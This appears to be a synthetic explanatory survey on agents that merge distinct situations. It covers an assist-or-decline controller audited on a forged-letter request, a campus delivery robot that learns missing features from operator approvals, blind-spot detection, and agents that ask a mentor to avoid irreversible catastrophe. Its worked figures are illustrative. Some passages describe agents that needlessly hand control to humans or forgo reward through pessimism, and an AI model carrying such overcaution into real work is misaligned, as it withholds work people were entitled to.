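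### How an average can hide a rare case

Suppose only one in 1,000 requests with code 00 is for a forged letter. The rule with the lowest average loss then assists every time. Assisting with a forgery has a loss of 0.8 and declining has a loss of 0.1, so each forgery has a regret of 0.7, but this adds only 0.0007 to the average loss. An audit of average loss would therefore find almost no information gap.

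Yet no rule using the code can keep regret below 0.3 for both the legitimate request and the forgery. The best rule declines with probability 4/7 and otherwise assists, so its regret is 4/7 × 0.525 = 0.3 for the legitimate request and 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.3 for the forgery. These figures don't depend on how rare forgeries are.

Li and Shen prove a general relation between the two measures. Let κ be the lowest achievable average regret for a group of merged situations, Γ the lowest achievable worst-case regret, and β the share of the rarest situation in the group. Then:

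β · Γ ≤ κ ≤ Γ

With one forgery in 1,000, this gives 0.0003 ≤ 0.0007 ≤ 0.3. If the average gap is large, at least one situation has a large regret under any rule. But a rare situation can have a large regret even when the average gap is small, and critical cases are often rare.

The rule with the best worst-case regret helps with the forged letter three times in seven, so a designer may not want it. A designer who thinks the controller must never help with the letter should assign a much higher loss to doing so, which would push the rule towards always declining. Guaranteeing protection for both users requires a better input or someone the controller can consult, such as a mentor.

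### What the audit found

Li and Shen began with 240 invented situations from 20 policy areas, including medical records, payroll changes and drone flights. In each area, a third of the situations called for asking, a third for declining and a third for assisting. They used 12 areas to choose features and train rules, and the other eight for testing. They later added 96 situations from eight new areas, and finalized them before SmolLM2 wrote any replies.

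Li and Shen tested Qwen2.5, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-4-mini, but collected human ratings only for SmolLM2. Two volunteers from the researchers' institution each rated 528 replies, three for each of 176 situations. They scored safety, policy adherence, usefulness, factuality and overall quality without knowing which response was meant to be correct. Safety and policy adherence together made up 60% of the loss. The raters agreed on joint scores for 100 replies, mostly because they had disagreed about whether the reply was acceptable. Li and Shen averaged the two raters' scores for the rest.

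The table shows the information gap when the controller has two features, with and without the text of the policy. The two autoencoders differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training data.

| Situations | Autoencoder | Features alone | Features and policy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 from new areas | A | 0.1484 | 0.1166 |
| 96 from new areas | B | 0.1334 | 0.1082 |
| 80 from the original areas | A | 0.0776 | 0.0345 |
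| 80 from the original areas | B | 0.0990 | 0.0353 |

The policy text reduced the gap every time but never closed it. The text could not have helped with the forged letter, because the same policy covers both requests. A policy lists the facts that matter, but the controller still has to find out whether they hold in each case. In the new areas, the average loss was 0.186 when the controller had the full situation, and missing information raised it by about 60% even with the policy supplied.

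The smaller gaps in the original areas are only slightly reassuring, because some of those areas were used to choose the features. The sample from the original areas also has only four situations per policy, compared with twelve in the new areas, so fewer situations can share a code once the controller is given the policy.

Safety ratings account for less than half of the combined gap. In the new areas, the gaps were 0.052 and 0.031 on safety alone, and both were about 0.20 on policy adherence. These numbers are not probabilities of harm.

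Li and Shen also had other language models score the replies. With two features and the policy text, the gap was between 0.033 and 0.056 for Phi, between 0.043 and 0.102 for SmolLM2, and about 0.137 for Qwen2.5. The automatic scores agreed poorly with the human ones. Their rank correlation on SmolLM2's replies was only 0.38. When declining was the right response, the automatic scorer gave the refusals an average loss of 0.52, while the human raters gave them 0.20. The audit is therefore better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

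### Adding features

The obvious fix is to show the controller more features. The next table gives the results of doing this for autoencoder A on the 96 situations from new areas, using human ratings and no policy text.

| Features shown | Information gap | Different codes | Situations whose code never appeared in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.148 | 4 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.130 | 10 | 2% |
| 8 | 0.093 | 17 | 34% |
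| 16 | 0.028 | 54 | 99% |
| 32 | 0.000 | 91 | 100% |
| 64 | 0.000 | 96 | 100% |

With 32 features the information gap disappears, but mainly because nearly every situation has its own code. A lookup table trained on the earlier situations would contain none of these codes and would have to guess. The controller has enough information in principle but has not learned what the codes mean, so the loss may move from the information gap to the fitting gap.

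The two features Li and Shen selected fail because they draw the wrong distinctions, not because there are too few of them. Three codes, one for each response, would be enough to choose perfectly, and two on/off features can produce four. For the 96 new situations, Li and Shen calculated that three codes are also necessary to keep the worst-case regret at or below 0.20, while a single code leaves it at 0.37. However, an encoder that produced the three ideal codes would already have solved the controller's problem.

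### Weak points in the evidence

The selected features may have been unusually poor. Under automatic scoring and without the policy text, they left gaps of 0.071 and 0.077 in the new areas. Randomly chosen pairs left about 0.077 on average, and many of those features are off for almost every request, so they give the controller very little information. The audit shows that the selected pairs fail, but a better selection method might find a pair that does much better, and Li and Shen do not claim otherwise. They also cannot tell where the information was lost. It may have been missing from the model's activation, or lost in the autoencoder, in the choice of two features, or in reducing each feature to on or off.

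Noise in the ratings probably makes the gap look larger than it is. Suppose two responses each have a true loss of 0.5, but each is independently rated 0 or 1 with equal probability. The lower of the two ratings then averages 0.25. The full-situation risk uses the lowest rating in every situation, so noise lowers it. The best rule on the features averages many situations before it picks a response, so noise usually lowers its risk less. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because in 93% of the new situations the response with the best human rating was also the one the policy called for.

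Li and Shen repeatedly resampled whole policy areas to check the stability of their results, and the gaps stayed positive. All eight new areas had a positive gap with the policy text supplied, so any resample of them would also have one. The check shows that no single area drives the result, but it does not test for errors in the ratings.

They chose the forged letter and the meeting request after inspecting the data, to illustrate a conflict they already knew about. The pair's gap of 0.2625 is more than twice the average in the new areas, so it is not typical.

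### Merging situations over many steps

The controller makes one decision per request. An agent that acts over many steps can lose more by merging situations, because an early mistake affects where it ends up later. Reinforcement learning researchers call such merging "state abstraction" and have proved limits on the loss it can cause.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, consider an agent that merges two states only if they are similar in value. For every action, the long-run value of taking it and then acting optimally may differ between the states by at most ε. If γ is the discount factor, the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one, the best policy for the merged states loses at most

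2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy for the original ones. The 2 appears because merging can make one action look too good and another look too bad. One factor of 1 / (1 − γ) comes from errors in estimated value that build up over time, and the other from repeating the resulting mistakes at every step.

If ε is zero, the agent loses nothing by merging states. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that researchers settle for similar values because finding states with exactly equal values often requires solving the whole problem first, which defeats the purpose of merging. But the bound weakens quickly as ε grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the agent can earn at most 10 in total and the bound is 200ε, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.05.

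The bound also measures something different from the information gap. It permits a large loss when two states have very different values, but merging them is harmless if they share a best action. The losses from assisting with the meeting request and the forged letter differ by 0.8, so the bound for a single decision is 1.6, although no loss can exceed 1. Li and Shen's calculation gives the exact loss, but only for situations already recorded and scored.

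The designer's choice of similarity measure also matters. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that predict the results of their own actions, points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in something the agent needs to know to choose safely. A system that learned to merge situations by reward alone could therefore merge situations it must distinguish to act safely.

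Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study agents that have to learn while acting on merged states. They measure how coarse the merging is by its representation scale:

ε_rep = H · η_R + ½ · H² · η_P

H is the number of steps in an episode. For any one action, η_R is the largest difference in reward between two merged states, and η_P is the largest difference in where the action leads, measured by summing the differences in the probability of reaching each merged group. A difference in reward counts once per step, but a difference in where an action leads can also affect every later step, so its contribution grows with the square of H. With 10 steps, an η_R of 0.01 and an η_P of 0.02, the representation scale is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, out of a possible total reward of 10.

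Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the representation scale limits the value an agent can lose per episode by treating merged states as one. In the worst case, any agent that acts on the merged states loses at least a constant fraction of this limit per episode, however much experience it has. For some of the learning methods they analyse, the regret from learning grows no faster than about the square root of the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, this regret grows about tenfold at most, while the total loss from merging can grow a hundredfold. With other methods, the regret from learning can also grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

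An agent that chooses for itself which states to merge may never discover that it has merged states with different best actions. If it judges a grouping by how well it can predict which group comes next, a coarse grouping can easily pass despite this mistake, and Kandemir and Çelikok show that the agent's own data will then never refute it. Under their assumptions, an agent avoids this trap if it judges all the groupings by how well they predict value. To notice that it lacks a feature, an agent needs some signal that its own grouping does not define, such as a reward that keeps differing from what it expected.

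## A delivery robot that finds out which feature it lacks

A robot that delivers packages on a college campus reaches a closed door and asks a human operator for permission to open it. The operator agrees, then refuses at the next closed door. The operator approves light doors and refuses heavy ones, but the robot's planner records only whether a door is open or closed. The planner therefore merges the two cases, and the operator's answers look random to the robot.

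Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, proposed a way for a robot to use its operator's answers to find out which feature it lacks. Li and Shen could measure their controller's information gap because they had a full description of every situation. A robot in use has no such description, but its operator can see the door, and the answers depend on what the operator sees.

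### Four levels of autonomy

The method extends a planning framework called a competence-aware system, which the same group introduced in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020). Whenever the robot picks an action, it also picks one of four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What happens | Feedback to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | The human performs the action | None |
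| Verified | The robot asks for approval, then acts | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | The robot acts while the human watches | Override or no signal |
| Unsupervised | The robot acts alone | None |

At doors and crosswalks, the campus robot is at first allowed only to ask for approval or leave the action to the human. It needs the human's permission before it tries a higher level of autonomy.

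The best level depends on how well the robot can predict the human's response. In a later driving simulation, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) set penalties of 10 for having the human act, 2 for asking and 1 for supervision. A refusal added 3 and an override added 10. The next table applies these penalties to the doors, assuming that half of them are heavy and that the human opens the door after a refusal.

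| Level | Light door | Heavy door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human opens the door | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask first | 2 | 15 | 8.5 |
| Act under supervision | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Act alone | 0 | Not allowed | – |

A robot that can't tell the doors apart does best under supervision, at an average cost of 6. If it could tell them apart, it would open light doors alone and leave heavy ones to the human, at an average cost of 5. It would then no longer need to ask or be supervised. In the 2022 simulations, those two levels were also worthwhile only while the system could not predict what the human would do.

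### From random-looking answers to a new feature

The robot's sensors already record more than its planner uses, such as the size and colour of each door. Designers leave most of these features out because each one multiplies the number of states the planner has to consider. The robot adds them back when the human's answers suggest that it needs them:

1. It finds a state and an action that it has met at least 30 times and for which it cannot predict any one signal with high confidence.
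2. It sets aside a quarter of its recorded answers for testing.
3. In the remaining records, it measures how strongly each unused feature correlates with the answers in that state. For each value of a feature, such as "heavy", it takes the strongest correlation with any one signal, positive or negative. It averages these over the feature's values and picks the feature with the highest score.
4. It trains a new predictor of the human's answers that includes this feature, and tests it on the answers it set aside.
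5. If the predictor is more accurate by a set margin, and no state that was predictable before has become unpredictable, the robot adds the feature and replans.

Before this process, the robot in the door example expects approval at 50% of closed doors. Once it adds door size, it expects approval at 100% of light doors and 0% of heavy ones. The robot chooses from a list of features, as the diagnostic methods do, but it keeps the chosen feature for all its later decisions.

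### The campus simulation

Basich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated campus. At first, the robot recorded only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated human also considered the visibility at each crosswalk, the size of each door and whether it had to be pushed or pulled. The simulation included decoy features too. Door colour matched door size exactly in one building, and whether a street was one-way matched the visibility at its crosswalk with one exception. The human gave a random signal 5% of the time.

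The researchers ran each experiment ten times and compared the robot with one that could not add features. When every trip had a random start and destination, the robot that could add features came to use the right level of autonomy in nearly 100% of states. It added the features the human used and ignored the decoys. When every trip had the same start and destination, the robot with fixed features used the right level in under 40% of the states it visited. It was more than 40 percentage points behind the other robot, although it had received over 100 more feedback signals.

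In the fixed-route test, however, the robot never found the missing crosswalk feature, visibility. It used only one crosswalk, where visibility never changed, so it could not learn from its records how visibility affects the human's answers. This does little harm on that route, because the answers vary only with the traffic, which the robot already records. But if that crosswalk has a clear view, the robot has no reason to expect a different answer at a blind corner elsewhere.

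A robot that had worked only in the building with matching colours would have a similar problem, since it could not tell whether the human cared about colour or size. To find out, it would have to visit a building where the two differ. The method learns from whatever deliveries come up and does not plan such visits.

### A threshold that does not fit its definition

Formally, the robot suspects a missing feature in state s if there is an action a for which every signal σ satisfies

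P(σ | s, a) ≤ 1 − δ

With four signals, the definition requires δ to be below 0.75, but Basich and colleagues report using 0.95. Taken literally, this means that the robot suspects a missing feature only if no signal has a probability above 0.05. Four probabilities that add up to 1 must include one of at least 0.25, so the robot would never have added a feature. Their 2021 follow-up, *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, rewords the definition but repeats the 0.95.

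Most likely, 0.95 is the confidence the robot needs, which would make δ 0.05. This standard is strict. The human answers at random 5% of the time, and a quarter of those answers are right by chance, so even a robot with every relevant feature could predict only about 96% of the human's answers. Two unexpected answers out of 30 would be enough to raise suspicion of a missing feature. The test on held-out answers therefore matters, because it should reject a feature that does not improve the predictions.

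### Later versions and a real robot

In the 2021 study, the simulated robot made 200 trips with random routes and found all four features it was missing. One was the time of day, which it used as a substitute for the number of pedestrians, because the human considered that number but the robot could not sense it. The robot ended up using the right level in roughly 100% of all states and over 90% of visited ones. The improvement across all states was small, because the robot with fixed features started at about 93%. Most states contain no door or crosswalk, and the robot could act alone in those from the beginning.

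Basich and colleagues also tried the method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot first took the shortest route and needed help with a pull door. After adding the type of door as a feature, it went through a push door but still tried another pull door, because it was not yet confident that the type explained the refusals. Finally, it took a longer route that had only push doors.

The 2022 study used simulated self-driving cars. One simulated passenger took over in bad weather at night, and another when a car was waiting behind. Neither circumstance affected whether the car's manoeuvre would succeed, so an engineer would have little reason to include it as a feature. In a task about overtaking an obstacle, the system came to use the right level in all or nearly all visited states after fewer than 50 signals.

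Basich and colleagues also analysed when two real safety drivers overrode a prototype car. The strongest correlation between any of 11 recorded features and any type of override was 0.40 for one driver and 0.55 for the other, and the feature involved was different for each driver. This fits the idea that the drivers considered things the system did not record, but a combination of recorded features might also explain their choices. The humans in all the simulations were programs with fixed rules, so the simulation results don't show how well the method copes with real people's answers.

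### What an answer is worth later

In the payment example, deferring could improve only one decision. The campus robot can gain more from deferring, because each answer it gets is also evidence about what it cannot see.

Suppose four in five closed doors are heavy. Using the costs in the table, asking first costs 12.4 on average, and leaving the door to the human costs 10. A robot that considers only the present door will therefore never ask. If it asks 30 times anyway, it adds 72 to its total cost. If it learns from the answers that size matters, and the human then allows it to open light doors alone, its average cost falls to 8 per door, and it makes up the extra 72 after 36 more doors.

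The overtaking simulation produced a case similar to the robot that never asks. Without the ability to add features, the car learned to give the human full control in many situations, including some it could have handled. It then received no more signals, so it could not discover its mistake. In this framework, deferring produces evidence only if the human responds to something the system proposes or does.

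In the 2022 framework, the system estimates the value of another answer and stops trying new levels of autonomy once that value is close to zero. But it calculates the value from its current description of the situation. After 1,000 answers split evenly between yes and no, one more would hardly change its estimate of 50%, so the calculated value is close to zero. Yet those 1,000 answers might be enough to identify the missing feature.

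### When the conditions fail

Basich and colleagues prove that the robot can eventually predict the human's answers in every state. The proof assumes that the robot's sensors already record every feature the human uses, that the human is consistent, and that every situation keeps coming up.

If the sensors don't record the feature, the robot may find a stand-in, such as using the time of day to estimate the number of pedestrians. A stand-in can fail where the correlation breaks down, for example during a holiday or an evening festival. If there is no stand-in either, no candidate will pass the test and the answers will go on looking random. The robot then keeps relying on the human, which is safe but takes up a lot of the human's time. Its failed search could still show designers where a new sensor might help.

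An inconsistent human also gives answers that look random, so the robot may search for a feature that doesn't exist. In a test of the 2022 framework with no missing features, the system needed roughly twice as many signals with a human who was 80% consistent as with one who was 90% or 100% consistent. Two operators with different standards could mislead the robot further. If the strict one works mornings and the lenient one works afternoons, the time of day predicts the answers well until their shifts change. Basich and colleagues suggest learning a separate model for each person, and a 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, extends the framework to several operators.

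The operator can also be consistently wrong. The robot learns to predict the operator, so it will learn to open doors that damage it if the operator approves. And if the operator can't see the difference between two doors either, the answers will not vary and the robot will have no sign that it is treating different doors as the same. Basich and colleagues were considering an additional signal that would let the operator say they are unsure, prompting the robot to gather more information before acting.

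Even when the human and robot share all the relevant features, the robot may miss features that are informative only together, like the two genetic markers. The 2022 version can test groups of features, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size.

### When one refusal is enough

Suppose 3% of closed doors open onto a staircase, and the operator refuses only those. The robot predicts approval with 97% confidence, so it never infers that it is missing a feature. The refusals look like human error, although they are the critical cases.

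In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) call a state a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks like that state to the agent. Their example is a self-driving car that was trained in a simulator without ambulances and later cannot distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without. Under this definition, a single refusal, or "unacceptable" label, is enough to prove a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can rule one out. If 5% of doors were dangerous, 30 randomly chosen doors would all be safe 21% of the time.

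The rule works only if the human never objects by mistake. The campus operator answers at random 5% of the time, so the robot would eventually mark almost every state as a blind spot.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' agent uses the features it has to predict where its blind spots are, and asks for help there. It does not identify the missing feature. The car, for example, might learn to ask when it sees a large vehicle. The researchers tested this on two games, using a program as the expert. In one, based on *Flappy Bird*, the agent has to fly low near copper pipes but cannot see what a pipe is made of. The table shows the results with an expert who objected only to serious mistakes. The rewards shown do not subtract anything for asking.

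| How the agent learned where to ask | Reward | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| It never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Corrections of its own moves | −125 | 14% |
| Expert demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, then feedback on its differing moves | −373 | 5% |
| It always asked | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best because they came from the places where the agent got into trouble. An expert flies low well before a copper pipe, so its demonstrations never include the positions the agent reaches by flying high. When the expert reviewed the points where the agent would have moved differently, it judged the early ones harmless. The agent learned not to ask there, flew high and did worse than if it had never asked. A robot that watches a human do the whole task may therefore learn little about its blind spots.

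### Separating missing features from mistakes

Unexpected behaviour can come from a missing feature or from simple error, and the two need different remedies. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, estimate both together. An observer who knows the full situation and the right action watches an actor perform a task. The observer assumes that the actor chooses well given the features it can see, except for some share of random moves, and uses Bayes's rule to calculate a probability for each combination of hidden features and error rate.

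One test of the method used a simulated agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not see colour. The agent moved at random 10% of the time. After 100 observations, the method assigned 70% probability to the correct conclusion, that the agent could see an object's position but not its colour. It estimated the error rate much less accurately, giving 40% as the most likely value. Including the error rate still helped. When the agent moved at random 30% of the time, a version that assumed almost no errors wrongly attributed some of the random moves to additional missing features. A campus robot that underestimates how often its operator slips could make the same mistake.

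The observer has to know in advance which features matter, so the method is better suited to developers testing a system than to a robot working alone. It can also be applied to people. In one experiment, participants cooked dishes from memory in a kitchen where they could not tell salt from sugar, and the method distinguished this problem from ordinary forgetting.

An agent can sometimes detect merged states without human help. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) compares two ways of estimating how much reward will follow a state. One averages the total rewards that actually followed. The other adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next state, so it relies on the agent's description of that state.

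Suppose every trip from the library leads to a light door and a reward of 1, and every trip from the gym leads to a heavy door and a reward of 0. The doors look the same, so the robot values reaching a closed door at 0.5. Averaging the total rewards from each starting point gives 1 for the library and 0 for the gym, but using the door's estimated value gives 0.5 for both. This mismatch is a sign that the robot is treating different states as the same. It could tell them apart by remembering where it came from. In a maze test, the mismatch was zero when the agent could see the full state and grew as the agent could see less.

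But if light and heavy doors turn up at random on every route, both estimates are 0.5 everywhere and the disagreement disappears. The comparison can reveal only distinctions that the robot could make using its memory, so it misses the one in the original door example, which requires a new observation.

### Features that people teach

If no recorded feature makes the right distinction, a person may be able to teach the robot a new one. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) builds on an earlier method called Feature Expansive Reward Learning. In the earlier method, a person teaches a robot not to pass over a laptop by showing it a few movements that start above the laptop and lead away from it. A neural network then learns a quantity that falls steadily along each movement, and the robot can use this quantity as a feature. In the newer method, the person can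 also move objects while the robot's motion stays the same, so any difference must come from the object that moved.

Two other recent methods let people explain what they want. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), users change the robot's set of features while it is in use, through several rounds of language feedback. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot identifies which features its training examples did not cover well enough and starts the exchange by asking about them. The answers clarify how features it already has should affect its behaviour, which is easier than finding a feature it lacks.

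Teaching requires a person who has noticed what the robot is missing, whereas the campus operator only has to say yes or no. But an operator who explains a refusal by saying the door is too heavy tells the robot in one sentence what it would otherwise need dozens of answers to work out. The campus robot could not use this explanation because it accepts only the four signals.

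## An agent that can ask a mentor when mistakes are permanent

The campus robot could learn from a refusal because it was still there for the next delivery, but a robot that opens the wrong door and falls down a staircase learns nothing more. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees assume that no mistake is permanent, and they rely on trying every action to see what works. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can cause a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, but can ask a mentor what to do. The mentor might be a doctor supervising an AI doctor, or a driver ready to take over a robotic car.

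### Why the total risk has to vanish

At each step, the agent receives an input and either takes an action or queries the mentor, whose action it then takes. Every action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs:

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus its own. The agent never observes a payoff, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only from what the mentor does.

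Learning theory usually requires the average regret per step to go to zero, which is too weak when mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent runs for T steps and adds a 1/√T risk of a fatal mistake at each one. The average goes to zero as T grows, but over a million steps the risk is one in 1,000 per step, and the chance of surviving them all is about e^(−1000). Even a risk of one in a million per step would leave only a 37% chance of survival. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as the planned number of steps grows. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor to go to zero, because an agent that always asked would be as safe as the mentor but would save the mentor no work.

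The standard is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can have low regret and still cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application.

### Too many separate things to learn

No algorithm can meet both requirements in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor goes to zero, there are problems in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe while the mentor never does.

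In their construction, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the safe one is chosen independently for each section. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, so the risk never jumps between neighbouring inputs. A query reveals the safe action for one section and nothing about the others.

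Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries. The agent makes no query in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there. It guesses wrong in about half of them, which covers about 450,000 steps. If the risk rises with a slope of 1, each wrong action adds an average risk of one in 40,000. Over 450,000 such steps, the agent's chance of survival is about one in 77,000.

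The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, each mistake would be so mild that the agent would survive at least 61% of the time even if it made one at every step.

### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. The construction with independent sections does not meet this condition, because each added section makes the class of possible mentors more complex.

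The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues builds on Hedge, a standard learning method that gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of candidates that disagree with the mentor. In outline, each step goes as follows:

1. The agent draws a candidate policy at random, favouring those with higher weights, and notes the action it proposes.
2. With a small fixed probability, the agent queries the mentor whatever the input is, and updates the weights.
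3. Otherwise, it finds the nearest input at which it has already seen the mentor choose the proposed action. If that input is farther away than a set threshold, it queries the mentor.
4. If the input is close enough, it takes the proposed action.

Hedge limits how often the agent chooses differently from the mentor, and the distance test limits how bad each of these mistakes can be. If inputs have n dimensions, the regret is at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the expected number of queries is at most on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

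For one dimension and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 queries. The agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001. It makes nearly all the queries at random, on a tenth of the steps, and the distance test accounts for about 10,000.

The 1% estimate of added risk leaves out other factors in the bound on regret. One is the natural logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million steps and would alone raise the estimate to 14%. The bound also grows with the complexity of the policy class and with how steeply the risk can change between inputs. The theorem shows that the risk shrinks as T grows, but it doesn't guarantee a small risk at a million steps.

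### Earning reward with no way back

People want an agent to do more than avoid harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward at every step and lets the agent's actions determine which situations it reaches, with no resets.

The basic difficulty is the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Under some earlier definitions, regret depends only on how well an agent does in the situations it reaches, so an agent in Hell counts as a success because no action there could do better. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor that starts from the same place and runs separately, so an agent in Hell misses nearly all the reward that a mentor in Heaven receives.

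The new guarantee for reward follows from the old one for safety. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the safety bound holds for every permitted payoff function at once. Some of these functions measure how likely an action is to lead where the mentor's action would have led. An agent that does well on all of them seldom departs from the mentor's path. Each step is worth at most 1, so the lost reward is at most about T times the bound on added risk.

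The extension also uses a learning method that needs fewer queries. The table shows the values of both sets of bounds for a million steps, again without constants and logarithms.

| Input dimensions | Added risk, 2024 | Queries, 2024 | Added risk, 2025 | Queries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 31,600 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 534,000 | 0.32 | 316,000 |
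| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

With one dimension, the lost reward in the 2025 version is also about 31,600 out of a possible million. With ten dimensions, the agent may have to ask on more than half of all steps, and the bound on added risk guarantees almost nothing. A patient's medical record easily has more than ten dimensions. These are worst-case limits, and real problems may be easier. The agent also starts with no data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that past examples would considerably reduce the number of queries.

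### Similar inputs and identical ones

Both papers rely on an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's action was safe for one input, it should be nearly as safe for a similar input. Write m(x) for the mentor's action at input x. The assumption is that some constant L satisfies

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The left side is the difference, in situation x, between taking the right action and taking the one learned from x′. Without some assumption of this kind, the agent could not afford a single mistake, and Plaut and colleagues show that avoiding catastrophe is then impossible even for simple policy classes.

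The assumption depends on how the agent measures similarity. In an example from the 2025 paper, two X-rays show spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would still treat the two cases as similar, while a better measure would place them far apart. The agent needs to know only the distance to the nearest relevant example, not the full description behind the measure. But that distance has to be right, and Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

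The assumption fails when a safe case and a dangerous case have the same representation. Suppose the campus robot records only that a door is closed, and the mentor has approved opening one such door. The next closed door leads to a staircase, and the mentor, who can see the stairs, would refuse. The two inputs are identical, so the distance between them is zero, and so is the right side of the inequality. The left side is the risk of falling, which is greater than zero, so no value of L can make the inequality true.

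The algorithm then lets the robot open the staircase door without asking, because the distance from that door to the approved one is zero, which is below any threshold, however strict. A refusal at an earlier staircase door doesn't help, because the approved door is still at distance zero. A distance test detects inputs unlike any the agent has seen before, so it misses merged cases, which look exactly like something the agent has seen.

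The random queries offer little protection. Suppose ten of a million closed doors lead to staircases, and opening one of those ten wrecks the robot half the time. A robot that queries at random on a tenth of its steps has a 55% chance of getting past each staircase, and about a 0.25% chance of getting past all ten. The mentor would get past all of them. The random queries might eventually produce contradictory answers for closed doors. In the earlier experiments, contradictory answers led the robot to add a feature, but this algorithm cannot add one.

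If a camera showed the stairs, the two doors would be at a positive distance from each other, and the robot could recognise the new one as unfamiliar. But the model lets the agent only act or ask, so the agent cannot choose to look. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the agent can observe everything relevant is a limitation.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

Another way to handle permanent mistakes is to build caution into the agent's planning. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that assigns a probability to each of many world models, which are hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

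In an invented example, a robot can take its usual route, worth 0.6, or an untried shortcut. It has three world models, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The shortcut is worth 1 under the first two and 0 under the third, in which it destroys the robot. With β at 0.95, the first two models are enough, and the robot takes the shortcut. With β at 0.99, the robot has to include the third model, so it keeps to the usual route. The shortcut is worth 0.98 on average, so the robot gives up an average of 0.38 per trip by being cautious.

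A mentor can reduce that loss. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy according to their probabilities, then calculates how well that policy would do in that world. The agent defers if the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero. If the robot is sure that the mentor would take the shortcut, and the margin is equally likely to be anything up to 2, the robot defers on about one trip in five. Once the mentor has taken the shortcut safely, the robot can rule out the third model and take the shortcut on its own.

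Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. For any such event, some world model matches the true environment until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before the event can't count against this model, so it always stays in the agent's set if β is high enough. An action that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero.

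The probability that the agent respects precedent in this way is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world model, and c is the prior probability of the model with the disaster divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. An agent that pessimistic must take almost every disaster it can imagine seriously. Letting the mentor act for a while first would help, because the true model would gain probability from the evidence.

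The agent can still improve on its mentor. Suppose heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor flips a fair coin to choose. At any level of pessimism, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter prove only what happens in the long run and give no limit on how long it takes. Also, nobody can run the full agent except with very simple sets of models.

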